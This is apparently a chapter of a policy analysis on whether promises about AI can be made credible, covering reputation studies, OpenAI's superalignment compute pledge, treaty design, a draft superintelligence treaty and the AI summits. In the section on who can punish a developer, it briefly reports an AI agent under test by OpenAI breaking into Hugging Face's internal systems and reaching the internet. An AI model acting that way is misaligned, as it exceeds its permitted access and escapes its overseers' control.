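*Revisiting Reputation* (2015), also by Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, replies that leaders learn about an opponent's interests partly from its past conduct. Once they conclude that the opponent cares little about an issue, they may mention only that conclusion, not the events behind it. In a crisis, leaders also focus on new information, such as troop movements, because they have already taken the past into account. Argentina's leaders invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 partly because Britain had given way in earlier colonial disputes, including Suez and Rhodesia. They discussed those disputes before the invasion, so a historian who read only the records of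 the crisis would have missed their influence.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied which states get challenged, using 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001. They gave a state a bad-reputation score of 1 in the year after it yielded in a dispute without using force, and lowered the score by 0.1 a year until it reached zero after a decade. They controlled for military and economic strength, distance, alliances, democracy and how many disputes the state had recently been in. A state that had yielded the year before was still more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years. Victory had a smaller effect in the other direction. States with no military victory in the past decade were 50 percent more likely to face a challenge than states that had won one the year before.

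A hidden weakness could have made a state both back down and attract challengers. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo still found a link between backing down and being challenged when they compared the same pairs of states over time. This rules out a permanent weakness as the explanation, but not a recent decline that their measures missed. Even so, their study is better evidence than Press's on whether backing down has consequences. Press shows that leaders seldom talk about an opponent's past retreats during a crisis, but those retreats could still have helped cause the crisis.

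The sceptics have a stronger case against the broadest version of the theory, in which a retreat anywhere damages a state's credibility everywhere. A reply to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks, a national security website, accepts that a state's record probably influences its adversaries, but denies that the United States must therefore intervene in one country to coerce another.

### What a reputation attaches to

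A reputation might belong to a leader, a government or a whole country, and it might cover everything a party does or only one issue. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that replacing the leader who had backed down did not erase a country's reputation for doing so. Countries that had not been involved in the original dispute reacted less strongly than those that had, but they were still about 60 percent more likely to challenge a state that had recently yielded.

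The effect of backing down depended heavily on the issue. A state that had backed down over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge the following year. Backing down over something else had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. These findings concern standing firm under threat, so applying them to promises about AI is an extrapolation. If they do apply, a new president inherits the record of earlier ones, but a good record on trade does little to make a promise about military AI credible.

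LeVeck and Narang argue in *How International Reputation Matters* (2017) that states judge a broken alliance commitment in context and give less weight to one broken in hard times. A violation is evidence of unreliability only if a reliable partner would have acted differently in the same circumstances. Costly signals depend on the same condition, since they are informative only when reliable and unreliable parties would behave differently. By this reasoning, a developer that skipped a promised safety test during a severe cash shortage would lose less trust than one that did so in a profitable year.

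In *How International Law Works* (2008), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman makes reputation central to his explanation of why states obey international law when no court can compel them. He also describes two other pressures, reciprocity and retaliation. In reciprocity, a state harmed by a violation stops complying itself. In retaliation, it accepts some loss to punish the violator. When a violation damages a state's reputation, even states it did not harm become less willing to make agreements with the violator, or demand more in return.

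In Guzman's account, the damage a violation does to a state's reputation depends on how serious it was, how clear the rule was, whether other states find out, and the violator's reasons. A state can have a good reputation in one field and a bad one in another. He also expects reputation to work best when the stakes are modest. Suppose a state expects to make ten more agreements worth 10 each, and a known violation would reduce what it gets from each by a fifth. It would lose 20, which is enough to deter a breach worth 15 but not one worth 100. The gain from breaking a promise to forgo a large military advantage in AI could easily exceed what the state would lose in later agreements.

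### Who can punish a developer

A developer that breaks a promise may have to answer to several groups, which differ in what they can see and how they can respond.

| Audience | What it can see | How it can punish |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Products, prices and published test results | Buy from a competitor |
| Investors | Accounts and what managers tell them | Withhold money, vote against managers or sue |
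| Staff | Much of the internal work, but not every decision by senior managers | Protest, resign or speak publicly |
| Regulators and lawmakers | What the company publishes or has to hand over | Ask questions, impose penalties or pass laws |
| Partners | Their own dealings with the company | End the collaboration or demand stricter terms |

Customers can leave quickly, but they can't see how much a company spends on safety research. Many of the people whom a dangerous model might harm are not customers. Customers will punish a broken promise by moving to a competitor only if they care about the promise more than about price and quality.

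Investors see more, but they may profit from the breach. The main example of a funder acting is Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying a promise to keep it a nonprofit. A jury rejected his $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and Musk said he would appeal. He is a poor example of an investor defending a promise because he also owns a competing AI company, as the judge pointed out during the trial.

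Even people with formal authority over a company may not know what it is doing. In testimony reported by Courthouse News, a former OpenAI director said the board was not highly confident that it was well informed. Lawmakers know even less. In 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing got into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The US House of Representatives afterwards had to ask OpenAI in a letter when the agent had reached the internet and which of the two companies had noticed first.

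Partners can have strong leverage, especially when they supply computing power, but they also share in the developer's success. OpenAI got much of its computing power through deals with Microsoft. Microsoft did not punish OpenAI for the alleged betrayal, and was itself a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, accused of aiding and abetting, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

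### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that, over the next four years, this work would get 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured.

Less than a year later the team no longer existed. Six people familiar with its work said that it never received anything close to the promised share (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team depended on an ordinary budget that the company reviewed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman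 and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and said the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The promise could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little for three years and most in the fourth. The phrase "secured to date" also fixed the amount while the company kept growing. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in 2023 and its supply doubled every year, it would have 800 three years later. A team given five units a year would get 5 percent of the total in the first year and about 0.6 percent in the fourth.

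In July 2024, five senators asked in a US Senate letter (2024) whether OpenAI still planned to honour the commitment. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise of 20 percent for safety-related research over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. In a post quoted by NDTV, Altman said the promise covered "safety efforts across the entire company" and that this was what OpenAI had announced the previous July.

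The original announcement supports him only in part. OpenAI said that many teams would contribute, so the compute was never solely for the superalignment team. But it set the compute aside for controlling superintelligent systems, and described work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as additional. Counting both kinds of work toward the promise makes it much easier to keep. The four-year period also runs until July 2027, so OpenAI could answer any complaint before then by saying that most of the compute was still to come.

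The staff who knew most had strong reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their shares. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never used it. Senator Charles Grassley wrote to the company, concerned that its agreements might be stopping employees from reporting problems to regulators. In its reply to the five senators, OpenAI promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms unless they bound both sides.

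Public pressure led OpenAI to make a clear concession on the exit agreements, which were easy to change and easy to check because any former employee could read the new terms. On compute, it led OpenAI only to restate its promise in looser words. OpenAI did lose staff, with at least six other safety researchers leaving within a few months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had gradually lost trust in the company's leadership.

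### The resignations of autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the AI industry. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. According to the Greek news report *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Reporter.gr), he had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere but concluded that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Several researchers had recently left OpenAI and other companies with similar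 concerns, but Coxon was among the first to leave Anthropic over safety.

Anthropic did not immediately comment. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that he considered the risk from present models low.

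Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models, beginning with more access for independent evaluators. Altman supported the idea and said OpenAI would give evaluators access too, according to StartupCafe's *OpenAI (ChatGPT) renunță la listarea la bursă în 2026* (2026), a Romanian report. He also ruled out listing OpenAI on the stock market that year. ynet's *סם אלטמן* (2026), an Israeli report, says he wanted to concentrate on safety work, while Anthropic kept its plans to list.

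Despite the timing, the resignations may not have caused the companies' response, because OpenAI had begun to slow down earlier. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August the company disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training and said that its largest planned training run was on hold. OpenAI also said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute costs, a figure unrelated to the 2023 promise. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, Anthropic saw no need to pause at that point. Coxon himself thought that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement between American developers more feasible. The same incidents could have prompted both the resignations and the companies' response.

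Someone who resigns in protest gives up a job, so outsiders have some reason to take the accompanying warning seriously. Resigning is less effective as a punishment, because it removes a critic from the company. Kahn's sources said that when Sutskever left OpenAI, the superalignment team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Staff also don't always side with those who want to restrain management. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees rebelled and he was back in less than a week.

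Staff can also punish a company by joining a competitor they trust more, which gives every employer a reason to protect its reputation. Coxon had already done this when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. When he came to distrust both and left the industry, Anthropic lost a researcher, but no competitor gained one by behaving better.

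## What a binding treaty adds to a promise

Two governments that want to limit their AI systems can announce the limit at a press conference or write it into a treaty in the same words. The treaty adds a series of legal steps, from negotiating the text to giving notice of withdrawal. Some steps make a breach easier to detect and prove, which raises p in the condition G ≤ p × L. Others increase what a state loses by a breach, which raises L, or reveal something about the state that joins.

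### From negotiation to exit

Diplomats negotiating a binding treaty have reason to argue over what each word covers, and a precise limit makes a violation harder to deny. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite it as a precedent for the model AI treaty they wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. They argue that numerical caps avoid disputes over looser wording. But a cap helps only if other parties can measure whether it has been exceeded. The two governments did not ratify the test ban until 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to estimate the size of an explosion.

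Ratification mainly provides evidence that support for a promise extends beyond the leaders who negotiated it, and may outlast them. An American president needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate to ratify a treaty. Before the European Union could join the Council of Europe's AI convention, the European Parliament had to consent, which it did by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

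A ruler who controls the legislature reveals much less by ratifying a treaty. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a statistical study of child health, notes that some governments may ratify human rights treaties with no intention of keeping them, to gain admission to an international organisation or to avoid criticism. Because such treaties carry few penalties, an insincere government risks little by ratifying, so ratification does not separate sincere governments from insincere ones.

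Once a treaty is in force, the state has a legal duty to perform it in good faith. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state cannot cite domestic law as an excuse for a breach, and a new government inherits the duties of the last one. This raises L somewhat, because courts, opposition politicians and other states can call a breach unlawful, but it doesn't make a breach easier to detect.

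The duty can also make a promise easier to keep. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes how Uruguay relied on the global tobacco treaty to defend its tobacco controls before a legal tribunal. A government that restricted AI developers might need a similar defence.

A breach also entitles the injured states to respond in ways that would otherwise be unlawful. They can suspend or end the treaty if the violation is serious. They can also take countermeasures, which means suspending another duty they owe the violator until it complies. Countermeasures must be proportionate and cannot involve military force. If the violator had broken only a pledge, the other states could still respond with unfriendly acts, such as cancelling aid, but they would break the law if they suspended a trade treaty.

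Countermeasures can therefore raise L above the ceiling that applies when the only punishment is to stop cooperating. Suppose a state values an AI agreement at 40, could gain 30 by cheating, and has a 0.5 chance of being caught. If its partners can only end the agreement, its expected loss from cheating is 20, so it cheats. If they can also suspend trade concessions worth 40, the expected loss is 40, so it complies.

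This works badly for human rights treaties. If one government mistreats its own citizens, another gains nothing by mistreating its own in return, and the law forbids countermeasures that violate fundamental human rights.

Dispute settlement can raise both p and L, because a ruling establishes that a breach occurred and may authorise a penalty. Downs and colleagues describe how this changed in world trade. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either side in a dispute could veto a ruling, and members used sanctions only once. Under the World Trade Organization, which replaced it in 1995, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. This system still needed the support of powerful states. The United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear cases. A losing government could then stall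 a ruling by appealing it.

Finally, a state may leave the treaty, and if it does so lawfully, the penalties for breach no longer restrain it. A notice period warns the other members that the state's intentions have changed and gives them time to negotiate, prepare or threaten sanctions. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and the Outer Space Treaty a year. Notice did not stop North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to test nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

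### Why governments often prefer informal agreements

All this takes time and limits a government's freedom. Charles Lipson's *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) argues that governments may avoid a treaty because they want to make a deal quickly, keep it out of public view, bypass ratification, or be able to change it easily later. To help settle the Cuban Missile Crisis, for example, President Kennedy privately assured the Soviet Union that American missiles would leave Turkey, a promise he could hardly have taken to the Senate in the middle of the crisis.

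Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that binding law is most useful when cooperation is valuable and cheating is both tempting and harmful. They consider it least attractive when states do not know how an issue will develop, because they could commit to something they later regret. Both conditions apply to advanced AI, so states have reasons both to want a binding treaty and to avoid one.

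If a government could easily ratify a promise but refuses to, its partners may suspect that it wants to keep the option of breaking the promise.

### Do treaties constrain states or screen them?

The selection problem in the school orchestra story arises twice with treaties, because states choose which treaties to write and which to join.

Downs and colleagues address the first choice by measuring a treaty's "depth", or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The 1979 SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required some cuts in missile launchers and bombers, but left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Compliance with it is therefore poor evidence that a legal duty can restrain a state that wants to build more. Later agreements did make deep cuts without formal enforcement, but Downs and colleagues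 hesitate to count these as evidence because the Soviet system was collapsing. In trade and European integration, the rules had become steadily stricter, and so had enforcement.

The second choice is at the centre of a dispute about the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. Governments decide when to accept this duty, and until then they can keep existing restrictions. In 2000, Beth Simmons compared members that had accepted with those that had not. She found that the first group was less likely to impose restrictions, even after she controlled for economic conditions, and concluded that the legal commitment affected what governments did.

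Alternatively, governments may accept the duty when they already expect to keep it. Suppose half of all countries have strong finances and restrict payments in 10 percent of years, while the other half have weak finances and do so in 60 percent. If only the strong ones sign, signatories will restrict payments one-sixth as often as the rest, even if the treaty has no effect. Researchers can correct for this by comparing countries with similar finances, but they have no data on some causes, such as a finance minister's private determination to keep markets open.

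In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) used a statistical model to try to account for these unobserved causes too. She found that these causes explained much of the difference and that the legal commitment itself did little to constrain states.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening does not rule out constraint. They objected that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about how the unobserved causes were distributed. They instead matched countries that had signed with similar ones that had not, and found effects close to those Simmons had reported in 2000.

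Neither method settles whether treaties constrain states or only screen them. Matching can only balance characteristics that researchers have measured, while von Stein's model relies on assumptions about unmeasured ones. The answer matters less to a state that only wants to predict whether its partner will comply, because ratification is evidence of that even if the treaty only screens. It matters a great deal to anyone who hopes a treaty will restrain a government that would otherwise build a dangerous AI system, because a treaty that only screens cannot do that.

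### What the wider evidence shows about enforcement

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest test so far of whether treaties work. It took ten years and reviewed 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties, which the team found by searching 11 databases and 24,096 records, as its lead author writes for Democracy Without Borders. After combining the results of the 82 higher-quality studies, the team concluded that most treaties had failed to achieve their aims. Only trade and finance treaties consistently worked, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security did not.

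Treaties with enforcement mechanisms were another exception. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, advise policymakers that such mechanisms could make treaties in other fields more effective. The team defined enforcement broadly, and the review's plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists legal penalties, fines and "naming and shaming" as examples.

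These results suggest that being binding is not enough to make a treaty work, but they don't show that adding penalties would fix an ineffective one. States may accept strong enforcement mainly where they already expect to comply, which is the selection problem again. Under trade treaties, a country that loses access to a market can close its own in return, an advantage that is hard to copy in other areas. The 224 evaluations also cover only a small part of the world's more than 250,000 treaties, probably those whose effects are easiest to measure.

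Two well-known treaties show how much depends on the activity states want to control. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged in 1992. Weapons laboratories can look like vaccine laboratories, so p was low, and the military gain seemed large. Negotiations on a system of checks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* calls treaties the strongest governance tool but predicts that states would now struggle to agree on new duties under the convention.

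The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A small number of companies made them, so production was fairly easy to track. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. Every UN member has joined, and production of the main chemicals has almost ended.

Downs and colleagues are sceptical even of this success. They point out that most of the early cuts came before ratification, and cite research arguing that polluters were already willing to make the reductions the protocol required. That criticism applies best to the first few years. Governments later tightened the limits and extended them to more chemicals, so a shallow agreement may have helped them reach a deeper one.

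Advanced AI resembles both cases. A few companies make the most powerful chips, as a few once made the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But a better training method can be known to only a handful of people, and is more like a germ weapon because it is easy to hide.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its AI convention covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how powerful a model may be.

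The Council of Europe's treaty (2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures on matters such as privacy, equality, transparency and accountability. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest a decision. Governments must have a process for assessing risks and must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The word "maintain" means that a state whose laws already cover these points need not change anything.

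The convention's duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice at any time. Norway chose to apply the principles, while Ukraine chose other measures. The European Union said it would apply the principles through its AI Act, which it had already passed.

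The convention has wide exemptions. A state does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law. National defence is outside the convention, and so is most research on systems not yet available for use. A government could therefore ratify the convention, comply with it fully and still build military AI that its rivals fear.

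Monitoring under the convention relies largely on governments' reports about themselves. Each government must report within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. A conference of the parties can discuss problems and make recommendations, but the convention provides for no international inspectors, court or penalties. Parties are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and can leave with three months' notice.

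In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. China did not help draft the convention, so it can join only once the treaty is in force and every party has agreed to invite it.

By late October 2026, only the European Union had ratified the convention, on May 15. The convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so if the last of these came in December 2026, it would enter into force on April 1, 2027. Until then, the signatories have only a limited duty not to defeat its purpose.

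The European Union's ratification is a clear case of screening. The EU plans to comply through a law it already had, so others can be fairly confident that it will comply, but they can't credit the convention with changing its behavior.

### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

Proposals to limit AI itself would require far more. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered an early draft that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and would have imposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The much more detailed model treaty by Scher and colleagues would prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The ban would last until experts knew how to build such systems safely, which could take decades.

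The draft's main limits are on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model and how many chips are in one place. It measures chips against the H100, an Nvidia processor.

| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Smaller training runs that use more than 10²² operations | Allowed with approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
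| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Running more chips together than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

Some developers were already exceeding the first limit in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous.

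The chip rule makes the training limits harder to evade. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At half that speed, a more realistic rate, they would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a developer could not easily train a prohibited model from scratch on unmonitored chips. But they would take only about two weeks to reach 10²², so a developer could avoid the approval process for a smaller model.

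Better training methods would weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Over three years that is a factor of 27, enough for the same 16 chips to do the four-year job in under two months. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

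A state that suspected a violation could demand an explanation, which the other side would have to provide within five days. It could also ask for an inspection, and inspectors would get access within 24 hours of approval. Penalties would range from closer monitoring to sanctions and the surrender of chips. As a last resort, states could sabotage, seize or bomb facilities to stop someone building superintelligence, and the other parties would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters.

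The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council that decides by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had cheated. For these two states, whose compliance matters most, p would depend heavily on what their rival's spies could discover, and L would depend heavily on what that rival was prepared to do alone. Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They think both governments would insist on verifying compliance for themselves, and note that no agreement can stop a state from acting in its own defence.

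The draft also authorises attacks on states that never joined. A treaty cannot create duties for states without their consent, so it could not make these attacks lawful. Scher and colleagues instead justify them as self-defence, but lawyers disagree about whether self-defence ever permits force before an attack is imminent.

### The case against AI treaties

One objection is that even people who fear superintelligence have not shown that a treaty is the right response. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for a treaty banning it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book makes a much fuller case that catastrophe is likely than that a treaty is the best way to avert it or that states must adopt one now.

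Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to agree on a treaty. Chips are spreading, which makes them harder to track, and once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as who can train another. They admit that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and propose starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines and advance notice of large training runs.

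In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) object to binding limits altogether. They argue that states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that authoritarian rivals would use American restraint to catch up or pull ahead. Checking compliance could require deep access to models, data and code, which governments and companies are unlikely to grant. They also doubt that countries with different values could agree on what "safe" AI means, and note that China declined to sign even a non-binding document on military AI.

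The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, gives some support to their warning about cheating. According to Downs and colleagues, two American aircraft carriers were about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, a Japanese cruiser was 20 percent heavier than announced, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Scher and colleagues cite the same treaty as a success because it made naval powers scrap dozens of large ships. Both descriptions are accurate, since a treaty can limit an arms race despite minor violations. But if, as Scher and colleagues believe, a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, an AI treaty would need better compliance than the treaties they cite as precedents achieved.

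The best reply is that McBride and Thierer assume a state would benefit from cheating by building the most powerful AI in secret, which may be wrong if the technology could destroy its maker. Suppose a state values being first at 100 and would lose 2,000 in a catastrophe. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, the expected value of cheating is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000, or −110, so it would hold back even if it were certain that nobody would find out. At 2 percent the value is +58, and only an expected penalty of at least that much would stop it. The expected value is zero at just under 5 percent.

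So whether states would keep such a treaty depends partly on how dangerous their leaders think superintelligence is, and experts disagree about that. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. A government that agreed with the majority, who put the chance lower, might well sign under pressure and then cheat.

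Countries that disagree over values could still agree to cap training operations. Such a cap does not require them to agree about what an AI system should say or believe, just as the cap on nuclear tests did not require them to agree about politics.

McBride and Thierer also argue that technology will advance too quickly for any treaty to keep up. They expect the cost of training advanced AI to fall rapidly, whereas nuclear weapons need scarce materials that inspectors can look for. Scher and colleagues share this concern, so their draft lets the treaty's technical director tighten limits immediately for 30 days, after which the council must approve the change. This would keep the rules up to date, but ratification would achieve less. A legislature would be consenting to limits that officials could later alter, so its vote would be weaker evidence that the country would accept the new ones.

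The last objection is that the leading country has the most to lose. McBride and Thierer think that giving up America's advantage in AI would endanger its security and let China shape the technology. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its lead under their treaty, but they value that lead much less. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They also believe that no country knows how to control a superintelligence, in which case building one first would offer little protection.

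The United States would lose less under a treaty that both sides kept than by pausing alone, because China would have to stop as well. If China kept going in secret and the United States had only a six-month lead, it would have little time to find out before China caught up.

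## Agreements between states without a treaty

Since 2023, governments have made most of their agreements on AI outside treaties, through summit declarations, matching press statements and, in one case, a spoken understanding that a minister described on television. No legislature ratifies these agreements, no court interprets them, and a government can drop them without notice. Some can still work, mainly when no party would gain by breaking them.

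### Coordination and restraint

Suppose two governments each need a standard form for recording AI accidents. Each gets 10 if both use the same form, because their engineers can then compare cases, and 0 if the forms differ. This is a coordination problem. Once they have agreed on a form, a government that switched alone would fall from 10 to 0. The gain from a breach, G, is therefore negative, so the condition G ≤ p × L holds and both governments will keep the agreement even if nobody checks for breaches or would punish one.

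Suppose two governments agree not to train models above a certain size. Each gets 10 if both comply and 4 if both break the agreement. If only one breaks it, that government gets 15 and the other gets 0. This is a problem of restraint, because each government does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, getting 15 instead of 10 if the other complies and 4 instead of 0 if it doesn't. While the other side complies, the gain from breaking the agreement, G, is 5, so the expected penalty must be at least 5 to sustain the agreement.

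Loose agreements suit coordination because each party only needs to know what the others will do, and a public statement is enough for that. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people in Connecticut where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not arrange it beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called an option that people pick because they expect others to pick it a focal point. A declaration can create a focal point where none exists. Even a non-binding announcement is believable in these cases, since a government that announced one option and used another would only hurt itself.

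Commitments to restraint need stronger enforcement, but informal agreements usually have weaker enforcement than treaties. Vague wording and a lack of inspectors keep the chance of detecting a violation low, and states cannot lawfully respond to one with countermeasures. Governments can partly make up for this by reporting regularly and putting pressure on one another. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, is not based on a treaty. Teams of officials from other countries assess how well each country follows its recommendations, and the task force publishes a list of those that fall short. Banks then treat business with listed countries as riskier, so a government can face real consequences for ignoring recommendations that are not legally binding.

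Informal agreements are also quick to revise, which helps when better training methods make a safety threshold outdated. Officials can change the threshold at their next meeting, while a treaty amendment may need approval from each member state's legislature.

### Pledge and review

The Paris climate agreement of 2015 is the best-known attempt to restrain states mainly through reporting and peer pressure. It is a treaty, but only its procedures are legally binding. Each country sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions and has no legal duty to meet it.

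Under the agreement, each country submits a new target every five years, which should go further than its last. Every two years, it reports its emissions and progress, outside experts review the report, and other governments can ask questions about it. The parties also assess their collective progress every five years and are supposed to take the result into account in their next targets. A compliance committee can help countries that fall behind, but it can't punish them.

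This arrangement brought in nearly every country, including many that would have refused a binding limit. But high compliance would again prove little, because each government chooses its own target.

The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* found that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries fully met their targets, and by 2.8°C under their existing policies. The targets were therefore too weak to meet the Paris Agreement's goal of staying well below 2°C, and countries were not on track to meet even those. Forecasts were higher in 2015, but cheaper solar panels and batteries explain some of the improvement, and nobody knows how much of it would have happened without the agreement.

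Pledge and review would probably do worse at limiting dangerous AI than at limiting emissions. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use, but a training run is easier to conceal. Climate change also depends on total emissions, so one country's failure makes the problem slightly worse and leaves time for another round of pledges. One reckless AI developer might leave no time for another round, and a five-year cycle would be far too slow.

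### The AI summits

Since 2023, governments have held a series of international summits on AI, each of which produced at least one non-binding text.

| Summit | What signatories agreed | Who signed | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | The most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and governments should cooperate to understand the risks | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None among the leading AI powers |
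| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Governments should work out at what point a model's risks become severe | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Governments should support voluntary projects on access to AI, skills and trustworthy systems | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | None among the leading AI powers |

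The Seoul statement came closest to a commitment that outsiders could check. Ministers intended to develop proposals for risk thresholds before the next summit, in Paris, and 16 companies also made their own safety commitments at Seoul. But the Paris statement contained no thresholds, and its signatories broke no rule by omitting them.

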